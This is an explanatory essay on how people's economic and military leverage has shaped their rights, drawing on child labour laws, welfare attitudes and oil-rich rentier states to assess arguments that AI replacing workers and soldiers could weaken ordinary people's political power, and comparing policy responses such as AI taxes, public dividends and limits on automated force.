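Children cannot vote and have seldom been able to strike, but most rich countries restricted child labor in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti argue in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005) that adult workers supported these laws partly because children competed with them for jobs.

Suppose a man earns 10 shillings a week and each of his working children earns 2. A ban on child labour makes workers scarcer and raises his wage to 13. His family's income rises from 12 shillings to 13 if he has one working child, but falls from 16 to 13 if he has three. Doepke and Zilibotti think support for bans grew as education brought higher returns in industry, because parents then had fewer children and sent more of them to school.

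The wish to protect wages can explain why workers' organisations campaigned for child labour laws, but reformers with no wages at stake campaigned for them too. The laws may also have done less than their supporters hoped. Carolyn Moehling (1999) found that American states' minimum-age laws had little effect on child labour between 1880 and 1910, when it was already declining. Children got less protection in farming, where many parents and employers wanted their labour. Congress exempted much farm work from its 1938 law, and American children as young as 12 could still legally work on farms decades later.

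### Who people think deserves help

Surveys can show whether people sympathize more with groups that have more leverage. *Making the Difference in Social Europe* (van Oorschot, 2006) used a 1999–2000 survey that asked people in 23 European countries how concerned they were about the living conditions of four groups. People were most concerned about the old, followed closely by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants. This order was much the same across countries and social classes.

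In an earlier Dutch study, van Oorschot had identified five things that people consider when they judge whether someone deserves help:

- Control: whether the person is to blame for being in need.
- Need: how badly off the person is.
- Identity: whether the person seems to be "one of us".
- Attitude: whether the person is grateful and compliant.
- Reciprocity: whether the person has contributed, or may do so later.

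Experiments that describe imaginary claimants have since supported parts of this list. Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen (2014) told people in Denmark and the United States whether a man on benefits was unlucky or lazy. Once told, Danes and Americans gave very similar answers, despite their countries' very different welfare systems. Tim Reeskens and Tom van der Meer (2019) found that Dutch people favoured native claimants over immigrants, and that almost no other trait of an immigrant could close the gap.

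The ranking does not follow economic leverage. People are more concerned about a bedridden woman of eighty than an unemployed man of thirty, although employers are more likely to need him. Self-interest may still play a part, because nearly everyone expects to grow old and few Europeans expect to become immigrants. The low ranking of immigrants also fits Arendt's view that people without membership are the most exposed.

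Survey respondents can express concern without giving anything up, so these results cannot show how much people would sacrifice. But English parishes, which had to pay for the relief they gave, favoured people in much the same order.

### Allies with power of their own

Captives on slave ships and children with severe intellectual disabilities gained protection that they could not have won alone. These examples contradict a strict version of the leverage view, in which people get only the protection they can force others to give them. A looser version, in which they need only somebody with leverage to take their side, is much harder to refute but explains much less. It cannot explain why Methodist voters used their influence for enslaved Africans instead of for cheaper sugar.

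Conviction largely explains why allies helped people with little power. British taxpayers paid for naval patrols that brought them no benefit, and priests in Nazi Germany risked their freedom to defend asylum patients. Other allies had something to gain, such as adult workers who wanted less competition, or members of Congress with disabled relatives.

The allies' success depended heavily on whether they had power of their own. Abolitionists could hold meetings, sign petitions and bring down a government. Pennsylvania's parents could turn to judges whose orders the state obeyed. German Catholics cared about their relatives too, but they had no free elections or independent courts, and could only threaten to weaken support for the war. Allies' conviction can therefore make up for a group's lack of leverage, but none of these examples shows that it would be enough if the allies had no leverage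 either.

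## States that do not need their people's work or taxes

Some governments hardly need their citizens' taxes, unlike those that British abolitionists and Pennsylvania's parents lived under. Qatar, for example, sells oil and gas abroad, relies on foreigners for most of its labour and does not tax wages. Oil-rich states like this are the nearest existing test of how a government behaves when it can fund itself without most of its people, and some writers on AI treat them as a warning.

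### The rentier-state argument

Economists use "rent" for income that comes from owning something scarce, such as an oil field. The political economists Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani applied the idea to Arab governments in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi defines a rentier state as one where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent". Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, points out that the definition covers copper as well as oil, but not crops, because farming needs many workers and the growers usually get the money.

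According to the theory, rulers with oil can avoid sharing power for three reasons. One is that they don't need to tax, so they can avoid the bargains over revenue that Tilly and Levi described. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on merchants for customs duties and loans. In 1938 the merchants forced the emir to accept an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. Oil exports began in 1946. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants, who lost much of their leverage but kept their wealth.

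Some specialists doubt that taxes lead to representation in the Middle East. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes there had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but still has no elected parliament. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in 2028, at 5 percent and only on very high incomes.

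Oil also gives rulers money for patronage, meaning jobs, gifts and contracts that keep people loyal. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, the elite has to pay for such transfers out of its own income.

The remaining reason is that oil can pay for repression. King Abdullah's package included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

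Ross also offers an explanation that depends less on rulers' actions. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic growth usually leads to democracy by creating educated workers whose specialized skills give them bargaining power. But a country can grow rich on oil without needing many such workers.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring democracy from 0 to 10. He checked whether states that relied more on oil exports scored lower five years later, controlling for their earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower. The effect was about 60 percent smaller when Ross allowed for the distinct history of the Arabian Peninsula. If anything, states that exported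 a lot of food became slightly more democratic.

He had less success in explaining how oil does this. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and businesses became more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by only 17 percent, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 percent. These are crude measures of the theory's mechanisms, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

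Oil-rich countries also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that oil no longer had a clear effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied this approach to data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Greater resource wealth went with less democracy in 8 of them and more democracy in 19, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

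Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that a country's own past can't show how it would have developed without oil. Most of the world became more democratic after the mid-1970s, so an oil state could have become somewhat more democratic and still have fallen behind other countries. They also argued that the long time series obscured a change in who received the profits from oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil strengthens rulers by giving them revenue, its effect should appear only after governments gained this larger share.

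The timing fits. The table shows the chance that a country became a democracy in any given year. "Major producers" are countries with oil income above $500 per person.

| Period | Other countries | Major oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

A country with a 3.51 percent chance each year of becoming a democracy has about an even chance of becoming one within twenty years, compared with about one in seven at 0.74 percent a year. Andersen and Ross found the same break when they reran Haber and Menaldo's models and let the effect of oil change around 1980. They could not prove that the nationalisations caused the break. Oil also explained only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984.

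Researchers have continued to dispute whether oil hinders democracy. Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on democracy or civil liberties. Another objection is that the data include several small oil monarchies but not the oil-poor monarchies that disappeared. Without oil, Kuwait and Qatar might have become provinces of larger neighbours. According to PoliSciData, David Waldner and Benjamin Smith found no link between oil and the survival of autocracies once they corrected for this bias.

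In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson conclude that scholars still don't agree on whether the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that great oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. That seems about right for the period since 1980. There is much weaker evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies.

### Oil and repression

A country can be undemocratic without torturing people, so studies of democracy don't settle how oil affects people's physical safety. In *A political economy of human rights*, DeMeritt and Young (2013) argue that repression costs a government tax revenue, because prisoners and dead people pay no tax and frightened citizens are less willing to pay.

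Suppose a crackdown reduces tax receipts by a tenth. A government that raises all of its £100 million revenue from taxes loses £10 million, while one that raises £90 million from oil and £10 million from taxes loses £1 million.

DeMeritt and Young tested this on 141 states from 1977 to 1999, using a nine-level scale of political killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They counted a state as an oil exporter if fuel made up more than a third of its export revenue. They controlled for democracy, income, war, violent dissent and the previous year's abuse. An otherwise typical state was about 12 percentage points less likely to be at one of the three mildest levels if it exported oil. Most of the shift was towards the middle of the scale rather than the worst levels. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers with oil still hold back somewhat because very harsh repression can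 provoke revolt later.

The result for oil exporters held after controlling for the Middle East and North Africa's generally worse record. With that control, a second measure, oil and gas income per person, had a clear effect on only one of three abuse scales. The study also relies largely on comparisons between countries, so it has some of the same weaknesses as Ross's early work. Still, it is reasonable evidence that the theory is right to predict more than a lack of elections.

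Oil also seems to make peaceful resistance harder. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) cites Kirisci and Demirhan's finding that nonviolent campaigns fail more often as a state's oil revenue rises. Governments with oil can spend more on their security forces, which helps keep soldiers loyal when protesters appeal to them.

### The Gulf states, Norway and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states vary widely in how they treat their people. The scores below come from the 2025 report by Freedom House, an American research organisation that scores countries from 0 to 100 for political rights and civil liberties. The numbers of citizens are approximate.

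| Country | Citizens | First oil exports | Powerful elected parliament by then? | Freedom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5.6 million | 1971 | Yes | 99 |
| Kuwait | 1.5 million | 1946 | No | 31 |
| Qatar | 350,000 | 1949 | No | 25 |
| Saudi Arabia | 20 million | 1939 | No | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1.9 million | 1990s | No | 5 |

Citizens of the richer Gulf states get free schooling and health care, cheap fuel and electricity, and often help with housing. In Kuwait, most citizens with jobs work for the government. Citizens of these states have limited say in how they are ruled. Qatar elected most of its advisory council for the first time in 2021, then abolished those elections by referendum in 2024. Citizens also have few ways to defend their benefits if the ruler changes his mind. Kuwait, for example, has withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people.

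Norway has kept both benefits and rights. Its government taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and saves the revenue in a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each resident. Under a rule that parliament adopted in 2001 and the government later tightened, it aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 percent a year.

Equatorial Guinea's people have received very little of the country's oil wealth. Teodoro Obiang seized power in 1979, long before companies found the main oil fields. By 2006 oil had given the country one of the highest average incomes in Africa, but about three-quarters of the population were poor, according to a household survey that year. Human Rights Watch reported that in 2011 the government spent only a few percent of its budget on health and education. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of embezzling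 public money, some of which he had spent on a Paris mansion and luxury cars. Obiang officially won about 95 percent of the vote in 2022.

The rentier theory explains why neither Obiang nor the Gulf's rulers had to share power, but not why the Gulf's rulers shared so much money. They may have feared revolt more than Obiang did, because army officers overthrew the kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya between 1952 and 1969. Gulf ruling families had also long depended on the support of tribes and merchants, and may have felt obliged to look after them. Either way, the fact that a government doesn't need its people does not determine how it treats them.

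### Whether democracy came before oil

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814, made ministers answer to parliament in 1884 and gave all women the vote in 1913. Drillers found the country's first big oil field in 1969. Norwegians therefore already had a free press, independent courts and competing parties to watch over the oil money when it arrived.

Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested whether this order of events matters more generally, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that greater dependence on oil and other resources made an autocracy less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. They also give Canada, Britain and the United States as examples of countries that had strong institutions before they found huge reserves.

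Those countries were rich as well as democratic, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or democracy protected them. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that both helped Norway, because its officials could correct mistakes and its government had no urgent need for new revenue. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing about 950 local governments within Brazil.

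Since 1997, a fixed formula has given Brazilian municipalities a share of the royalties from offshore oil, based partly on how their coastlines face the wells. Local politicians can't influence the formula, and wells far out at sea bring their towns little except the royalties. Offshore discoveries and rising oil prices gave some towns a windfall more or less by chance. Where local institutions for checking officials were weak, the money helped incumbents win re-election. They hired more public employees, spent more on administration and campaigns, and got more people to vote. Bhavnani and colleagues expected no such effect where institutions were strong, and their results support that expectation.

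The study gives better evidence than cross-country comparisons do that institutions affect what politicians can do with oil money. But a Brazilian mayor cannot abolish elections or command an army, so the study cannot show whether institutions would restrain a national government.

Guyana is a more direct test, because it was a fragile democracy when it began producing oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll (2026) find in *Ballots over Barrels* that its democracy has recently weakened, but not because of oil. They blame deep ethnic divisions, a winner-take-all electoral system, and parties that care little for democratic rules. It may be too early to judge the effect of oil money after only a few years.

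Venezuela had held competitive elections for forty years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. He went on to weaken the courts and the press, while high oil prices paid for popular social programmes. Decades of elections had not made the country's institutions safe. Venezuela does not exactly contradict the Norwegian pattern, because it exported oil long before it became a democracy, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on whether democracy or oil came first.

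Norway is also an imperfect test of whether rights can last without leverage. Norwegians pay income tax and a 25 percent sales tax, and money from the oil fund covers only about a quarter of the government's budget. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall, but the state has never stopped needing most of its citizens to work.

### Whom oil states still need

Even governments funded almost entirely by oil need workers to produce it. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah, and production fell from about 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million. The strike contributed greatly to his fall. Venezuelan oil workers went on strike against Hugo Chávez in December 2002, but he dismissed about 18,000 of them, restored production and stayed in power. Gulf governments can deport migrant workers who strike.

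Rulers also need soldiers who will obey them. The shah had spent heavily on his army, but it declared itself neutral in February 1979 and his government collapsed. Some rulers have reduced this risk by hiring foreigners, who have fewer ties to the people they may be ordered to shoot. Moroccan troops guarded Obiang for many years, and Bahrain has recruited many of its police from Pakistan and other countries.

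Foreign buyers have leverage too, but they seldom use it to protect an oil state's citizens. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations cut off nearly all Iraqi oil exports. Ordinary Iraqis became much poorer, while Saddam Hussein stayed in power until an American-led invasion in 2003.

The Gulf's most generous states also have unusually few citizens. Qatar could give each of its citizens $50,000 a year for about $17.5 billion. The same payment to each of Nigeria's roughly 230 million people would cost $11.5 trillion, dozens of times the country's annual economic output. Qatar's rulers can therefore be generous while giving up only a modest part of their income, but Nigeria's rulers could not match them with oil money even if they wanted to.

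## What changes if AI replaces workers and soldiers

Qatar's government can do without most of its citizens' work only because foreigners do it instead. Capable enough AI and robots could let a government do without the foreigners too, and eventually without human soldiers and police. Since 2025, several writers have argued that ordinary people's rights would then weaken even in rich democracies. At the end of 2026, governments still needed human workers and soldiers.

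### How much work AI had taken over by late 2026

The American economy was strong in 2026 and unemployment was low, according to the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. This is partly why politicians had barely discussed AI's economic effects before that year. As late as 20 November, Gene Sperling, a former senior economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, was still asking in *On AI* (2026) what the government should aim for if AI caused major job losses.

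Unemployment figures understate how much work AI can do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. He expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, but thought it was probably not displacing workers yet.

Forecasts about particular jobs have sometimes been badly wrong. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, as The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out.

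In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones expects "weak links", the steps that limit output, to slow the effects of automation. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. If a job has ten one-hour steps and AI does nine of them instantly, the worker gets ten times as much done, and any further gain depends on the remaining step. Until AI can do that step, the people who do it have a lot of leverage. Amodei thinks such gaps close quickly, often within months, because companies train each new model on the tasks the last one did badly.

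Armies also still need people. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, but each side still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and Ukraine was short of them.

### The argument that protection would weaken

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues think people keep governments and markets working in their interests both deliberately, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and simply by being needed. An economy that runs on human work and spending has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. They suspect that being needed matters more, and that people overlook this because they have always been needed.

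Taxes on personal incomes and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of the US government's revenue, so the government loses money when people can't work. If most revenue came from AI companies' profits instead, educating people would no longer bring in much tax, and a government would lose less by restricting their liberties. No one would have to plan this change, because a firm or country that kept people in jobs AI did better would fall behind its competitors.

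Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people stay comfortable but have little influence, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. The severe outcome is a reason not to assume that a rich society could support everyone at almost no cost. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and the Cherokee lost their homes because other people wanted their land.

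Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine put more weight on what powerful people would choose to do. The title of their work, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), refers to the "resource curse" of oil states. They expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up, starting with new graduates and ending with executives. Companies and governments that no longer profit from people's skills would then have little reason to invest in them. But oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens, from Norway to Equatorial Guinea, so the comparison does not show that neglect is inevitable. It may also understate the danger, because every oil state so far has needed human workers and guards, even if some came from abroad.

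In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho expects worse than neglect if AI develops very far and very fast. He argues that elites would have a motive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no motive to support a basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. Elites might even see no reason for most people to exist once machines could supply what elites wanted more efficiently. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. It also depends on an elite that cares about almost nothing but its own gain, like the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Having no use for people is not in itself a reason to kill them, and even slight concern for others could lead a very rich elite to feed them.

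Amodei worries more about democracy. He thinks its final safeguard is that the economy cannot run without ordinary people. If it could, a few extremely rich people could control government policy without using force. He points out that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American output in the late nineteenth century. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Rockefeller's wealth did not stop the government from breaking up his oil company in 1911 or introducing a permanent income tax two years later. But the country still needed its workers then, so we cannot infer from his case what would happen if it didn't.

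In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the Covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to work in person. Technology created many jobs for networkers in the twentieth century, and he thinks this large, educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can learn to do almost anything a person does through a screen, so companies and government departments could grow larger while fewer people ran them, even without mass unemployment.

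Myerson's version is closest to current conditions, because AI is already good at office work and much less useful for nursing or plumbing. Caretakers would keep some leverage, since a nurses' strike would still close a hospital. But they would have less influence inside the large organisations that decide how to use money and machines.

Workers who still have leverage could use it before they lose it, for example by demanding a guaranteed income in return for accepting automation. The commitment problem makes this a poor bargain, because the income could be withdrawn once machines did the work and the policing, and workers might never be able to threaten anyone again. They would do better to demand something that is hard to take back.

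### Soldiers and police who can refuse

A strike is useless against a ruler who needs no workers, but a crowd may still bring him down if his soldiers refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human soldiers and police restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders.

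Soldiers who refused orders have decided several revolutions. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on demonstrators one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. But a few refusals are rarely enough. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, and other soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. A court later sent Xu to prison for five years.

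Automation would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Suppose he can spend $1 billion a year on keeping his forces loyal. With 100,000 soldiers, that is $10,000 each. If 1,000 people can operate machines that do the same job, he can pay each of them $1 million, choose them more carefully and watch them more closely. Those operators would have enormous leverage, and the ruler might well fear them, but they would have few ties to everyone else.

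AI could also make protest harder to organise. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to allow far more surveillance, which could let a government predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on officials.

It matters whether machines replace workers or soldiers first. If workers lose their jobs while armies are still human, the soldiers will have unemployed parents and friends, and may hesitate to act against them. If machines replace soldiers first, people can still stop the economy by refusing to work, but a government can punish refusal much more easily. Serfs and enslaved people were in a similar position, because others needed their work and could force them to do it.

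The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that designers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as human officials should. Such agents could replace part of what conscientious soldiers now do. But a government might be able to retrain a model it controls to obey illegal orders in an afternoon, far faster than it could persuade a whole army to do so.

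### Whether the welfare state already has the answer

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), the welfare policy writer Matt Bruenig thinks people are looking for exotic solutions to the old problem of supporting people without jobs. He points out that Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Governments already know how to support them through tax-funded unemployment benefits, health care and child allowances, he says, and a more productive economy makes these easier to afford. His editor, John Thomason, adds in an introduction that most Americans have no job at any given time, counting children, retired people and full-time carers.

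This is good evidence that a society can support a jobless majority, but weaker evidence against the argument about leverage, because these non-workers live among people who do work. About 2.7 workers pay into Social Security, the American public pension, for each person drawing from it. The workers are often the children or parents of those they support, and they expect to be old or sick themselves one day, much as the players in Vanderschraaf's game take turns at being helpless. If nobody's work were needed, the money would have to come from the owners of machines, some of whom might never expect to rely on a public pension or hospital.

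Congress has not always supported people when it knew how, even when they were children with working parents. In 2021 it raised its payments to families to as much as $3,600 a year for each young child, and child poverty fell to 5.2 percent on the government's broader measure. Congress let the increase lapse after a year, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent. Thomason concedes in the introduction that whether Americans will use the solutions they have "is another matter entirely".

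Bruenig also doubts that a few companies will collect most of the gains. He counted 650 language models on one popular service, including free ones he considered close to the best. By December 2026 the best freely downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Competition this close should hold down prices and profits, which is a fairly strong reply to Amodei's fear of giant AI fortunes. But it doesn't answer Carvalho, who says his argument about elites' incentives holds even if the AI industry is competitive. A ruler could still buy replacements for his workers from one of the competing companies, and he would then no longer need the workers.

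Bruenig suggests that AI might even make wages more equal by reducing the premium employers pay for educated workers. Myerson expects much the same change but fears its political effects, because he credits educated workers with helping democracy spread.

### Whether people would still have work to sell

Economists often reply that people will always find work because of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as each does what it is relatively good at. A made-up example shows how far this helps:

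1. An hour of a robot's time costs $10. In that hour it can write 1,000 reports or clean 20 windows.
2. A person can write one report in an hour or clean four windows.
3. The robot therefore writes a report for one cent and cleans a window for 50 cents.
4. The person is worse at both jobs but much less far behind at windows, so employers can use robots for reports and people for windows.
5. They will pay a window cleaner no more than $2 an hour, since a robot would clean the same four windows for that price.

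The person has a job but may not earn enough to live on. If hiring and supervising people costs more than $2 an hour, nobody will offer the job. Amodei makes both points, and he thinks that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile.

Comparative advantage is also a poor guide to how much leverage people have. When a cleaner who earns $1 an hour quits, it costs the employer at most another $1 an hour. People get leverage from being hard to replace, and everyone could have a job and still be easy to replace.

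### Whether the law, property and the vote would hold

Hanson argues that the strong leave the weak alone because taking their property would endanger a legal order the strong also rely on. AI would probably not change this quickly. Rich people would still own companies, make contracts and want courts to enforce them, and the same rules would benefit anyone who held shares in those companies. But a government can still single out owners who are easy to identify, and the argument gives no reason to expect protection for people who own nothing.

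According to Federal Reserve figures, the poorer half of American households hold about 1 percent of the shares and mutual funds that households own. AI could make the country very rich without making these households any less dependent on others. Hume thought abundance would make property rules pointless only if every individual had plenty. Broad ownership would be a better reply to the argument that rights depend on leverage if it already existed.

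Citizens of democracies would also already have the vote when AI began to replace them, unlike the subjects of most oil monarchies when drilling began. They could use it to tax the new wealth or to share out its ownership. The vote is only a legal power, but officials may keep honouring it for a long time, as they have for American 18-year-olds since the draft ended.

Rich people would probably try to influence those votes. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $16 billion on the 2024 US federal elections, a little over 2 percent of Musk's fortune in January 2026. A small group could afford to outspend everyone else at every election for decades, though money often fails to win elections.

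### Human worth and usefulness

The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a formal letter of Catholic teaching on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Pope signed it on 15 May 2026, choosing the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's letter responding to the conditions of industrial workers. In that letter, Leo XIII called it shameful to treat people as things to make money from, or to value them only for their physical strength.

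The Church applies the same principle to mental ability. A Vatican note on AI, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), warned against valuing people by the work they can do. It taught that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, so it does not depend on skills or achievements. By this teaching, a person whose work is no longer needed loses no worth, and society owes that person as much as before.

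This contradicts Gauthier and Hobbes, but not Kulveit and colleagues, who predict how institutions will behave. The teaching affects behaviour only if people with power act on it. The Church has roughly 1.4 billion members, many of whom vote. But a regime with automated armies and factories would have less reason to care what Catholics thought than the Nazis had when Bishop von Galen protested.

### What the proposals rely on

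Most American proposals rely on taxes and payments. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to tax companies' use of AI, measured in computing power and in tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. The revenue would pay for public jobs like those of the 1930s, and it would rise automatically if AI use grew and caused layoffs. Myerson would spend the revenue from an AI tax on education, because people and employers will invest less in human skills as AI gets better.

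Others would give everyone money. According to The New Republic, trials of basic income have usually paid no more than about $1,000 a month, which isn't enough to replace a job. Paying that to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, slightly more than the $3 trillion in yearly revenue that Amodei imagines for the whole AI industry, including chip makers. The payments would be easier to afford if AI made the rest of the economy much richer.

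Voters are not keen on direct income support either. In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 percent preferred income support. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, cash benefits also failed to win broad support under President Biden. Sperling thinks the goal should be full employment, partly because of the dignity of work. A job the government creates to keep someone busy can provide income and dignity, but it gives them leverage only if other people would miss the work.

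An AI tax could also weaken the public's position. Kulveit and colleagues fear a state funded by AI profits instead of its citizens' taxes, and a successful AI tax would create roughly that. The government would have more reason to listen to the companies paying the tax than to the people receiving the money. Carvalho thinks AI companies could eventually threaten whole countries by withdrawing services those countries rely on, the equivalent of a national strike.

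Proposals for ownership are meant to avoid this dependence. An essay from the LPE Project criticises basic income for redistributing money after the fact while the same people still own the machines and make the decisions about them. Sperling describes growing interest in an "AI dividend", which some politicians would pay from a national version of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend.

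Alaska shows that a share in a public fund isn't the same as property. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, facing a large deficit, cut each resident's dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, because the legislature and governor decide each year how much to pay. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but residents have no right to a particular payment. Shares in a citizen's own name would be harder to take, though poor people might soon sell them.

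People would also have to own a great deal to replace their wages. Amodei imagines AI companies worth about $30 trillion. If Americans owned all of them through a fund that paid out 3 percent of its value annually, each person would receive about $2,650 a year.

Some proposals would spread power more widely. Myerson wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. He has argued in earlier work that elected local governments let politicians prove themselves and then challenge national leaders. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, so that ordinary people can use it to earn a living without depending on a few companies. Governments could also limit automated force by law, for instance by requiring human police to make arrests and human soldiers to control weapons.

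| Proposal | What it relies on | What could happen if those in power turned against it |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | Law and yearly budgets | Payments stop within a year or two |
| Tax on AI | Law and tax collectors | The tax continues, but the money goes elsewhere |
| Dividend from a public fund | Law and yearly budgets | The fund survives while the dividend shrinks |
| Shares in people's own names | Property law and courts | The government has to seize or dilute them openly |
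| Limits on automated force | Law, and the people in the forces | Repeal is quick, but replacing the people takes years |
| Stronger local government | Separate officials, revenue and police | The centre has to abolish or defeat it |
| AI that people run themselves | Copies on many computers | The copies keep working while people have chips and power |

Guaranteed income would probably fail first, although it would help people most directly while it lasted. Shares would last longer, at least if seizing them alarmed other owners.

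Limits on automated force would last only if they left many people in the police and army who could refuse an order. A written ban on killer robots would do little against a ruler who already owned them. Limits on automating the army are also hard for one country to adopt alone, because its rivals might automate theirs anyway. Limits on the police and on troops used at home don't have this problem, because keeping people in those jobs gives foreign armies no advantage.

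Local governments can resist only if they have money and legal standing of their own. In 1986 the British Parliament abolished the Greater London Council, whose leaders had clashed with Margaret Thatcher's government. American states would be much harder to abolish. But state governments took the vote from Black Southerners, so stronger local governments may do little to protect people whose neighbours dislike them.
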